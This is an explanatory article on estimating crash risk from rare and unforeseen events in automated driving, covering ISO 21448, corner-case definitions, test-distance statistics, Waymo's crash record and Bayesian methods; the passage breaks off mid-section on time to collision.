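# Estimating uncertainty and risk for rare and unknown events in autonomous driving

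## What tail and open-class events are, and what has to be estimated

Anyone who builds, licenses or insures an automated vehicle needs to know how often it will hurt somebody. For ordinary traffic, they can estimate this largely by counting. Counting fails for events that happen once in many millions of kilometres, and it fails more thoroughly for kinds of events that no engineer has thought of. Research on both problems draws on statistics, machine learning and safety engineering, and its terminology is still unsettled.

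A *tail event* is a driving event of a describable kind that is so rare that little or no data on it exists. For example, a row of cones might run diagonally across the right-hand lane of a freeway at night, with a police car behind it with its lights on. A driving system may well have names for the cones, the police car and the lane closure, and its engineers can describe the scene in advance, build it on a test track and vary it. But some variants, such as one where half the cones lie flat and the police car is on the wrong side of them, are so rare that the recorded data contain few or no examples.

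An *open-class event* involves an object, behaviour or situation outside every category that the developers built or trained the system to recognise. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a manoeuvre that could be one, the "traffic break", in which a California Highway Patrol car swerves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while someone clears debris or a crash ahead. A system might have categories for a police car that is parked, driving normally or chasing someone, but none for one that closes a freeway this way. The software would still detect a police car, but the nearest description it has for the behaviour would be a slow vehicle changing lanes, and the usual response to a slow vehicle is to overtake it.

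Whether an event counts as tail or open-class depends on the system and the date. A traffic break is routine to a highway patrol officer. Once a developer has described it and added a category for it, it is no longer an open-class event for that system, though it may still be a tail event.

### The driving system and its operating domain

In a modular driving system, *perception* turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects with classes and positions. *Prediction* estimates how each object will move over the next few seconds. *Planning* chooses a path and a speed, which the controls carry out. Failures in different parts can look alike from outside the car. For example, on 18 May 2026, seven Waymo robotaxis drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road-safety regulator,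 attributes this to a failure to recognise the construction zone, a wrong ranking of hazards, or both. An *end-to-end model* uses one neural network to turn sensor data into a path, replacing most of this chain. Such a network may have no explicit list of classes, in which case "outside every category" has to mean "unlike anything in its training".

No current system drives everywhere. A driving system's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to operate. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses the definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016, which also includes time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The geographic part of an ODD can be drawn on a map. For example, a map in the files of the California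 Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) shows Waymo's ODD in Northern California, with lighter shading for the extension that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025.

Restricting the ODD is the easiest way to remove hazards. A system that never drives in snow will not crash in snow, provided it detects when snow begins to fall. But restriction does little to prevent unexpected events. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) points out that novel situations also occur inside a well-specified ODD. The specification is also coarse. An engineer can list "intersection, rain, dusk, pedestrians", but not every colour, texture and reflection that a camera might record there. Abrecht and colleagues call the possibilities at that level of detail practically infinite.

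### Risk as a sum over scenarios

Safety engineers typically describe risk as exposure multiplied by severity, as Abrecht and colleagues note. For a driving system it helps to separate out the chance that the system fails in the situation to which it is exposed. *Risk* is then a sum over scenarios:

$$R = \sum_{s} f_s \, p_s \, c_s$$

Here $f_s$ is how often the vehicle meets scenario $s$ per kilometre, $p_s$ is the chance that the system fails in that scenario, and $c_s$ is the average harm from such a failure.

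As a made-up example, suppose a fleet meets a coned-off lane once every 50,000 km, mishandles one in a thousand of these closures, and injures an average of 0.1 people per mishandled closure. Lane closures then contribute 0.2 injuries per 100 million km. A large fleet can collect the data needed to estimate all three factors.

For a truck that sheds its load in fog just ahead of the vehicle, the frequency is unknown, but engineers can estimate $p_s$ and $c_s$ without waiting for the event to happen. They can simulate it thousands of times and find, say, that the system fails in 20% of runs, then use crash physics to estimate an average of perhaps 0.5 injuries per failure. The simulation may be wrong, but people can assess and dispute the method. If the event occurs once in 100 million km, it adds 0.1 injuries over that distance, half as many as the lane closures. If it occurs once in 10 million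 km, it adds one injury per 100 million km, five times as many as the closures. A test programme of 10 million km would record no such event about 90% of the time in the rarer case and about 37% of the time in the more frequent one, so recording none would do little to show which frequency is correct.

Even after the division into three factors, $p_s$ is hard to estimate because each scenario covers many concrete situations. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) gives the example of a car driving through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. If a system fails only when the car exceeds 55 km/h and the pedestrian exceeds 5 km/h, an engineer who draws both speeds evenly from their ranges will see a failure in about one run out of 32, or 3%. But if that combination makes up one real crossing in a thousand, the true figure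 is 0.1%. Even a perfect simulator therefore gives the wrong failure probability unless somebody knows how often each variant occurs. Frequencies have to be estimated within each scenario as well as for the scenario itself.

For an open-class event, all three factors are unknown because the scenario is not on the list. Without a description of the scenario, a developer cannot look up its frequency, stage it or work out the harm. The full risk is therefore $R_{\text{listed}} + R_{\text{unlisted}}$, and a calculation from a catalogue of scenarios gives only the first term. Halving every failure probability in the catalogue halves $R_{\text{listed}}$ but may leave $R_{\text{unlisted}}$ unchanged.

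Abrecht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that rare and unlisted events are negligible. First, a rare event with severe consequences can add as much to the total risk as a frequent event with mild ones. Second, the distribution of driving events may have a heavy tail, where probabilities fall off more slowly than exponentially, in which case the many rare kinds of event together contribute too much to the total to be safely ignored.

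### An estimate for the fleet and an estimate for the scene

The word "risk" is used for two different estimates in this field. Engineers make an *offline* estimate of the harm a fleet will cause over a year or a hundred million kilometres. They have weeks to make it, using driving logs, crash records and simulation. Many times a second, the vehicle makes an *online* estimate of its uncertainty about the scene in front of it, using only its own sensors and software. A regulator needs the offline estimate to permit a service, and the planner needs the online estimate to decide whether to brake.

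An estimate of fleet risk and a vehicle's confidence in what it detects cannot replace each other. A fleet average of one injury per 10 million km doesn't help a vehicle decide whether the grey shape ahead is a plastic bag or a block of concrete. Even if a vehicle is 99.9% confident about every object it reports, that doesn't show that its fleet is safe, because the confidence may be wrong in the very scenes that the training data lacked. The two estimates do inform each other. Rahmani and colleagues, who divide the detection of unusual scenes in a similar way, note that online detection lets a vehicle keep only the interesting recordings, while offline analysis of recordings, simulations and controlled experiments can find subtler patterns than a real-time check.

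The division matters because of open-class events. The offline sum has no term for an object that nobody has described, but a vehicle can still slow down for an object it cannot identify.

Researchers classify the uncertainty in the online estimate by its source. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise or chance in the scene, and more training data does not remove it. For example, a road worker standing at the edge of the coned-off lane, facing the traffic, may or may not step out in the next two seconds. A model trained on recordings of ten thousand workers in the same stance could learn that 2% of them step out, but it still could not predict with certainty whether this one will.

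*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and suitable data could reduce it. Electric scooters are the standard example. Abrecht and colleagues observe that many detection datasets contain none, so a detector would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. A prediction model may then expect the rider to move at walking pace when they are actually moving several times as fast. Adding a few thousand labelled scooters to the training data would largely correct this error.

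The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the equipment. A sharper camera that showed where the road worker is looking would turn some of the apparent chance into something a model could learn. Suitable data can reduce epistemic uncertainty only if someone knows which data to collect. A model's ignorance of an open-class event is epistemic by definition, but nobody can collect the missing training data until the event has occurred or someone has imagined it.

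### The four areas of ISO 21448

The main international standard for this kind of danger is ISO 21448, "Safety of the Intended Functionality" (SOTIF), published in 2022. It covers cases where nothing has broken but the vehicle behaves dangerously because its design or specification was not good enough for the situation. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic components.

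Abrecht and colleagues use a road sign to illustrate the chain of causes in the standard. A perception network has a latent weakness because it has never been trained on signs that resemble a certain new stop sign. This weakness usually has no effect until the vehicle meets the sign. The sign is the *triggering condition*, a circumstance on the road that turns a weakness of the system into hazardous behaviour. The network misreads it and the vehicle drives on. However, if the network mistakes the new sign for a different sign that also requires stopping, the vehicle stops and no hazard arises. The same perception error can therefore be harmless or lethal depending on how the rest of the system responds, so an error rate for perception does not translate directly into $p_s$.

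The standard also sorts the scenarios within an ODD by two questions: whether the engineers know of the scenario, and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give the numbering:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

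The aim is to reduce the risk from Areas 2 and 3. Discovering a dangerous scenario moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and redesigning the system to handle the scenario safely moves it to Area 1.

"Unknown" describes what the engineers have not identified, and "open-class" describes what falls outside the system's categories, so an event can be one without being the other. Area 3 includes combinations of familiar things that nobody wrote down. An engineer may also know of an object for which the network has no class. If that object is hazardous, it belongs in Area 2, and engineers can stage and measure it. Estimation is hardest for events missing from both the software's classes and the engineers' list.

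According to Birkemeyer and colleagues, the standard offers sixteen methods for evaluating *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all safety measures have been applied, but no method or metric for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are and how probable they are. Yet Abrecht and colleagues cite its clause 11 as requiring developers to validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, so developers must show that Area 3 is small without a way to measure it from the standard. Clause 13 also requires developers to monitor vehicles in the field, partly to check whether the estimate was right.

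### What "corner case" means

Much of the technical literature uses the terms "corner case" and "edge case", interchangeably, rather than "tail event" or "open-class event". Rahmani and colleagues found no agreed definition. They quote Koopman and colleagues, who define an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention, and concede that it stops being one once designers have dealt with it. Vater and colleagues also include situations that are new but not rare, such as the first e-scooters in a city. They reserve "edge case" for an extreme value of one parameter and "corner case" for an unusual combination of normal values. By these definitions, very heavy rain is an edge case, while moderate rain, a low sun and a white trailer together make a corner case.

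Another tradition sorts corner cases by where the oddity lies. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, summarise the levels and map them onto two classes of their own:

| Level | What is unusual | Class in Schmidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Sensor values, as when glare overexposes much of the image | Co-variate |
| Domain | The look of the whole scene, as in fog | Co-variate |
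| Object | A thing of an unfamiliar kind, such as an unknown animal | Semantic |
| Scene | Known objects in an odd place or in unseen numbers | Mostly semantic |
| Scenario | The course of events, as when a pedestrian jumps out from behind a car | Either or neither |

Schmidt and colleagues object that such lists reflect what people find odd. One earlier taxonomy counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the conditionally automated systems that BMW and Daimler sell operate only in traffic jams. They propose defining corner cases by the training data instead. An input $x$ with its correct label $y$ is a corner case if the distribution of the training data gives the pair almost no probability, $P(x,y) \approx 0$. In a *semantic* corner case, the label is new but the image as a whole looks familiar, as when an aeroplane appears on an otherwise normal street. In a *co-variate* corner case,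 the image as a whole looks unfamiliar even though its labels are familiar.

This amounts to a definition of *out-of-distribution* (OOD), which means drawn from a different distribution than the training data. It is more objective than "unusual", and it correctly implies that fog stops being a corner case once it is added to the training set. But it still requires judgement, because someone has to decide which images count as similar. No two camera images agree in every pixel, so counting exact matches in the training data would give practically every new image a probability of zero. For the co-variate kind, Schmidt and colleagues estimate density from the network's internal representation of images, for instance by the distance to the nearest training examples, so the result depends on what that network has learned to represent.

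Rare, difficult and out-of-distribution are different properties, and much of the confusion comes from treating them as one. *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines its subject as "rare but complex" situations of high relevance to safety. An overturned truck on a straight, empty road in daylight is rare, but a vehicle that detects it from 300 metres away has ample time to stop, and its developers may have included plenty of overturned trucks in the training data. Fog is common in many places, but it is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on clear days. A new paint scheme on the city's buses is also out-of-distribution, but probably harmless.

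They also affect different parts of the estimate. Rarity concerns $f_s$, difficulty concerns $p_s$, and whether a scene is out-of-distribution determines how far we can trust a value of $p_s$ measured on data like the training set. A team that collects the scenes on which its model performs worst has a set of difficult scenes but does not yet know how often they occur.

A search for unfamiliar inputs would miss the case of a child who runs out between parked cars. The training data contains children and parked cars, and quite possibly this same sequence of events. Before the child appears, the image shows an ordinary street, so an out-of-distribution detector has nothing to flag. Schmidt and colleagues treat such cases separately because the information that matters is not in the image. The vehicle needs a rule of behaviour for them, such as driving slowly past parked cars.

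## Estimating crash risk from miles driven

The most direct way to estimate a fleet's risk is to let it drive, count the crashes and divide by the distance. This doesn't require a list of scenarios. On public roads a fleet meets lane closures, shed loads and events no engineer has thought of, about as often as they really occur, so the crash rate includes both $R_{\text{listed}}$ and $R_{\text{unlisted}}$. But serious crashes are so rare that a fleet may have to drive hundreds of millions of miles before the count gives a useful estimate, and the result strictly applies only to the software and roads that produced it.

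### Choosing an acceptance criterion

Before crashes are counted, someone has to set an *acceptance criterion*, the stated level of risk that a developer must show its system does not exceed. ISO 21448 requires one but does not specify the level. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the rationales that the standard offers for choosing it.

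Under a *positive risk balance*, the system must prevent more harm than it causes, usually by comparison with human drivers. *GAMAB*, from the French for "at least as good overall", compares the system with a similar established one. *ALARP*, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires developers to keep reducing risk until doing so further would cost far more than it is worth. A fourth rationale, *minimal endogenous mortality*, bases the risk limit on the natural death rate of the healthiest age group.

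These rationales can lead to different verdicts on the same vehicle. Suppose human drivers have one death per 100 million miles and a new robotaxi has 0.8, which gives it a positive risk balance. But if a comparable service already achieves 0.3, the new robotaxi fails GAMAB, and if a cheap extra sensor would lower its rate to 0.5, it also fails ALARP. Stellet and colleagues have proposed a much stricter rule, "effectively no fleet incidents". A fleet of 100,000 vehicles that each drive 200,000 miles covers 20 billion miles in its lifetime, so it would have to be about 200 times safer than those human drivers to expect less than one death.

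### From the criterion to a test distance

Annex C of ISO 21448 works through an example with automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it predicts a collision. The hazard is that the car brakes unnecessarily and the car behind runs into it. The example uses rear-end collisions caused by human drivers as its benchmark. An engineer divides the distance driven in a country each year by the number of such collisions. With made-up figures of 300 billion miles and 30,000 collisions, the average distance between collisions is 10 million miles. A safety factor of two would then set the limit at one unintended braking per 20 million miles.

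To turn this rate into a test distance, the standard uses the Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently and at a constant average rate. A system with a true rate of $\lambda$ events per mile then has a chance of $e^{-\lambda n}$ of driving $n$ miles without one. A bad system can therefore pass by luck, and the test has to be long enough to make that unlikely. If $A$ is the highest acceptable rate and $\alpha$ is the tolerated chance of passing a system that is worse, the required distance without an event is

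$$\tau = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A}$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, $-\ln\alpha$ is almost exactly 3, so the car must drive 60 million miles without unintended braking. Rearranging the formula gives the "rule of three", which states that after $n$ miles with no events, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$.

The 95% confidence level means that a system with a crash rate above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. The probability that a passing system's crash rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the rate was to be below the limit before the test.

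According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard sets no minimum confidence. The choice matters because the test distance required at 99% confidence is 4.6 times the distance at 63%. (They give 4.6 as the factor relative to 67%, but the formula gives 4.2.) Requiring higher confidence also makes good systems more likely to fail the test. At 95%, a system twice as safe as required still has a 78% chance of failing, and one ten times as safe has a 26% chance. After a failure, the developer can't keep driving until the average looks better, because that would give bad systems a second chance to pass by luck.

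Developers can shorten the test by accounting for how often unintended braking causes a collision. Suppose another car is following closely in one out of ten cases of unintended braking, and its driver fails to stop in one out of ten of those. Then one case in 100 ends in a collision, so the acceptable rate of unintended braking is 100 times higher, and the test distance falls from 60 million miles to 600,000. This reduction depends entirely on the two fractions, which may come from data on other cars. Betschinske and colleagues warn that the fractions can depend on the system under test, particularly for continuous automation, which influences the situations it gets into. The calculation also ignores the statistical uncertainty in the fractions.

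### The RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same arithmetic to deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would need to drive $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to cover the necessary distances, so test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

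The distance needed grows quickly if the fleet is only a little safer than people and deaths do occur. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites RAND's figure of about 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43, a gap roughly large enough that chance is no longer a good explanation.

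The website Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. The objection is sound because deaths in the same crash are not independent, but counting crashes only raises the required distance to 291 million miles.

A decade later, driving that distance is feasible. In a June update, Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver. At that rate, 275 million miles take about 16 months. But the company is driving those miles with paying passengers, so Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about evidence *before* release still stands.

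### Waymo's 271 million miles

The largest public record comes from Waymo. Its safety page covers 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, with no human driver, through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's vehicles had 95% fewer crashes (55 fewer) with a serious injury or worse than the human benchmark. These figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. The city figures are consistent with two of the three occurring in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

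Three is a small count, so the rate should be reported with an interval. The lower limit of the exact 95% Poisson interval is 0.62, the average count at which three or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance. The upper limit is 8.77, the average at which three or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Waymo's rate of serious crashes is therefore between 0.2 and 3.2 per 100 million miles, against a benchmark of about 21. If the benchmark is exact, the reduction is between 85% and 99%, which is too large to be due to chance.

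The results for individual cities show why the interval matters. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same miles, so the true reduction is probably at least 63%. In Atlanta, they would have had about two, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none, so the Atlanta figure by itself is almost no evidence of a reduction.

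Small changes in the data would also change the overall figure. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't obtain the report in time. If two such cases were later confirmed as serious, the count would rise to five and the lower bound on the reduction would fall from 85% to 80%. The conclusion would still hold, but the two-digit precision of "95%" depends on a handful of cases.

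### What the same miles show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths because, it says, it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. The rule of three gives a rough estimate of the distance needed. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the American death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives NHTSA's preliminary figure for the first half of 2026 as 1.02. At that 2026 rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would produce about 2.8 deaths.

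The three serious crashes may include fatal ones, so the number of fatal crashes could be anywhere from zero to three, leaving aside cases still marked unknown. The following limits come from the Poisson formula:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles | Miles needed to bring the limit down to 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 294 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 465 million |
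| 2 | 2.32 | 617 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 760 million |

Even with no fatal crashes, the mileage to June would only just support a claim of matching the 2025 human rate, and would not support one for 2026. The required distance was 252 million miles at the 2024 rate, and it increases as human driving gets safer.

The national rate is also a poor match for a robotaxi fleet. It includes driving on rural highways, on freeways and in snow. It also counts each death once, whereas a fatal crash between a robotaxi and another car counts against the fleet whoever dies and whoever caused it. Ordinary crash statistics have the same mismatch. Waymo's page lists 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Per million miles, that is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles, and only the second figure is comparable with a fleet's count. Waymo has published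 a benchmark for fatal crashes that avoids these problems and plans to use it once its fleet has driven enough miles.

### How fair the comparison is

Waymo builds its benchmark from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its vehicles drive most. The benchmark covers only surface streets, not freeways, where Waymo says it has limited mileage so far. The comparison therefore doesn't cover the closed freeway lanes that seven Waymo robotaxis entered in May 2026.

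The remaining mismatches bias the comparison in both directions. People fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this in its figures for all injuries but not for serious ones, so the human record on serious injuries probably looks somewhat better than it is. But the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, which favours Waymo. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re made a stricter comparison, over 25 million miles, with human drivers in recent models. Bodily-injury claims for Waymo were 90% lower than for those drivers and 92% lower than for all drivers, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

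Independent researchers can check much of this, since Waymo publishes the crash list, mileage and benchmark counts for download. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American insurers' road-safety institute (IIHS), reaches the conclusion in its title, but describes how much work it takes to reconcile the two kinds of crash report. The institute also points out that companies must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo provides its mileage voluntarily, but most of its competitors provide none, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transport research institute, whom Waymo quotes in its June update, thinks the mileage is sufficient for a direct comparison and that the agreement between cities supports the result. Her comment carries some weight, but it is not a replication, and even an independent analysis has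 to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

### What prior knowledge can save

A developer normally has some reason for confidence in a vehicle before it drives its first public mile, from simulation, track tests or a separate safety system that can stop the car. The Poisson bound ignores this information. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor can express such confidence as a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible crash rates, and update it with the miles driven. But if there are few or no crashes, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. For example, two standard priors, both meant to express ignorance, give different answers to the RAND question. With a flat prior, the answer is again about 275 million miles. With Jeffreys' prior for the Poisson model, which puts more weight on rates near zero, it is about 176 million, even though there is no additional evidence about the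 vehicle.

*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Strigini, Zhao, Salako and others developed, requires less from the assessor. The assessor states a probability $\theta$ that the vehicle meets an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, for example a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. They also state a lower limit on the rate any vehicle can achieve, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

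If no deaths have occurred, the worst prior has only two possibilities. With probability $\theta$ the vehicle just meets its goal, and otherwise its rate is only just above the limit $p$ that the developer wants to claim, where testing is least likely to expose it. To reach confidence $c$ in the claim, the fleet then needs approximately

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c/(1-c)}{\theta/(1-\theta)}$$

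miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues apply the method to RAND's question, with $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, a goal 100 times lower and a confidence of 95%. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. One who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million. At 50%, the formula gives 273 million, so prior knowledge saves miles only for someone who already thinks it more likely than not that the vehicle is 100 times safer than people. At 95%, the formula gives zero miles, because the assessor was convinced before the test began.

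The result therefore depends on how $\theta$ is estimated. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the fraction of similar systems that turned out to be free of safety faults after passing similar verification. They place most hope in simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is reasonable for known hazards but much weaker for open-class events, because a subsystem verified against a list of hazards may not react to one missing from the list.

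No amount of driving can support a claim of a rate below the goal $\varepsilon$, since the assessor never stated any belief about lower rates. A single death also greatly increases the miles required. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death. The classical calculation they use for comparison requires 243 million miles, while the conservative method requires 3.9 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. The conservative figure is so high because the worst prior now places the good vehicle at the floor, where the death rate is so low that one death almost rules it out.

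The method also applies to decisions made in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the "confidence bootstrapping" of Bishop and colleagues, in which a small fleet drives first and each period without a failure justifies a somewhat larger deployment. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues consider some form of this practice inevitable, because a safety claim made before deployment always has a real chance of being wrong. Deploying in stages limits how many people can be hurt if the claim is wrong while the evidence accumulates.

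### When the assumptions fail

Every calculation so far assumes that each mile carries the same crash risk, independent of the others, but real miles differ by place, software version and what other vehicles in the fleet are doing.

Treating the crash rate as constant can mislead when a fleet changes where it drives. The human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. If a fleet moved half its San Francisco driving to Phoenix, its overall crash rate would probably fall even if it became no safer in either city. Comparing the fleet's crash rate in each city with that city's benchmark removes most of this error, but not the part caused by conditions absent from every city in the record, such as regular snow.

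**Independent events.** Every car in the fleet runs much the same software. If one misreads a flooded underpass, others arriving in the same storm will probably misread it too, so incidents can occur in clusters. The Poisson formula assumes independent incidents, so it overstates how much evidence a million miles without a storm provide. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) deals with such dependence by adding the chance that one failure is followed by another as a second unknown in the conservative method.

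Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total, and that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for a comparison. Both points are true, and each release has so few miles because updates are frequent. Suppose one release drives 20 million miles, which takes the fleet about five weeks, without a serious crash. The 95% upper limit on its serious-crash rate is then 15 per 100 million miles, only 30% below the human benchmark. The pooled record shows a much larger reduction, but that is evidence about the new release only if the update did not make the software less safe.

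Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a new version needs, depending on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim in the RAND example. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, B needs 19 million miles of its own, and if they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million. That is more than the 69 million that A needed from scratch, because the assessor was 90% sure that A met an ambitious goal but has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. The same figures apply when an unchanged vehicle moves to a new city.

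Estimating crash risk from past miles assumes that the operational design domain (ODD) and the world stay the same. Adding freeways or airports to the ODD introduces conditions that the earlier miles never sampled. The world also changes independently of the developer, as it did when electric scooters appeared. For open-class events, this is the most serious gap. A crash record reflects unnamed hazards that were on the road during the test, at their natural frequency, but it contains no information about kinds of events that begin to occur afterwards. The record can also put an upper bound on how often crashes happen, but not on how severe a single crash can be.

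Missing detail in the record can cause similar problems. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows the car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor has to guess how many were of each kind. They show that even an assessor who tries to use such coarse data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

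Calculating under ideal assumptions is useful even though those assumptions can fail in many ways. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, one of the developers of the conservative method argues that if a claim fails even when every past mile counts as fully relevant, it certainly fails in reality. The calculation is therefore better at refuting claims than at confirming them.

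### Attempts to shorten the road test

Betschinske and colleagues, whose work the supplier Continental funded, reviewed ten ways to reduce the required test distance. They rated each method on whether its effect can be calculated, what threatens its validity, what is still missing before engineers can use it, and how much knowledge of the system's internals it requires. They call the ratings subjective. They found a significant gap in every method and no alternative that could fully replace road testing.

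Several of the approaches replace one difficulty with another. *Sequential testing* evaluates the evidence continuously, so a test can stop early or continue after an event. Betschinske and colleagues analyse one version of it. When the risk of passing a bad system is set at 1%, this version can require less distance than an ordinary zero-event test only if the developer accepts at least a 92% chance that a system good enough to pass will fail. Its main advantage is that the test does not have to restart after one event.

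Redundancy could make a very low miss rate easier to verify if the sensing channels fail independently. If two independent channels each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, both miss it once in 100 million, and engineers can test each channel's rate separately. But independence is hardest to defend for unusual objects. If neither channel's training data contained an overturned trailer, both may miss it for the same reason, and the combined rate is then far closer to one in 10,000 than to one in 100 million.

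Developers can also replay old recordings through new software, which saves driving as long as the hardware stays the same. A new or repositioned camera produces different data, and Betschinske and colleagues found no published method for showing that recordings converted to match the new setup are a valid substitute. Planning routes through difficult places would produce more events per mile, but the results would need correcting for the biased choice of roads, perhaps by importance sampling. Nobody appears to have done this for road tests. Researchers widely support testing by scenario but haven't agreed on how much coverage is enough, and developers still need road data to find out which scenarios exist.

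The review also shows that two standards imply different amounts of road testing for systems that drive themselves under limited conditions. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving, suggests that they need about as much as today's driver assistance. The derivation in Annex C of ISO 21448 would give a distance that Betschinske and colleagues call infeasible. If the draft's lower figure is adequate, the rest of the evidence has to come from sources other than road testing.

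Events that happen more often than crashes are one possible source of evidence about crash risk. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted trends to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, when a human driver took over from the software. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests, but argue in their 2020 paper against basing safety decisions on them. Fewer take-overs may mean that the software has improved, that the test drivers have become more trusting or that the routes have become easier, and the fraction of take-overs that would have ended in a crash can also change. Betschinske and colleagues see more promise in precursors that engineers can measure on the road or inside the system, such as false collision predictions that almost trigger the brakes. Engineers can then use extreme value theory, the statistics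 of unusually large or small measurements, to extrapolate from these precursors to crashes that have not happened.

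## Estimating crash risk from near misses

A vehicle that crashes once in 500,000 km may come within 1.5 seconds of a crash a thousand times over the same distance. Many crashes begin like a near miss and differ only in the last second, so near misses can help estimate crash risk. Engineers can measure how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest ones and extend the curve to the point of contact. This can estimate the crash rate from data without a single crash, whereas the Poisson bound gives only an upper limit.

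The older traffic conflict technique multiplies the number of near misses by a fixed ratio, say one crash for every 5,000 near misses. That ratio has to come from crash data, and one measured on human drivers may be wrong for software. Extreme value theory doesn't need the ratio, because it uses the near misses to estimate how quickly encounters become rarer as they get closer. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), Songchitruksa and Tarko applied it to right-angle crashes at urban intersections in 2006. The main assumption, according to the same paper, is that the process behaves smoothly enough to extrapolate to levels that nobody has observed.

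### Measuring how close an encounter came

*Time to collision* (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. For one car behind another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car that is 30 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a TTC of 3 seconds. If the gap isn't closing, the TTC is infinite, even for a car that is following five metres behind a truck at 110 km/h and would hit it if the truck braked.

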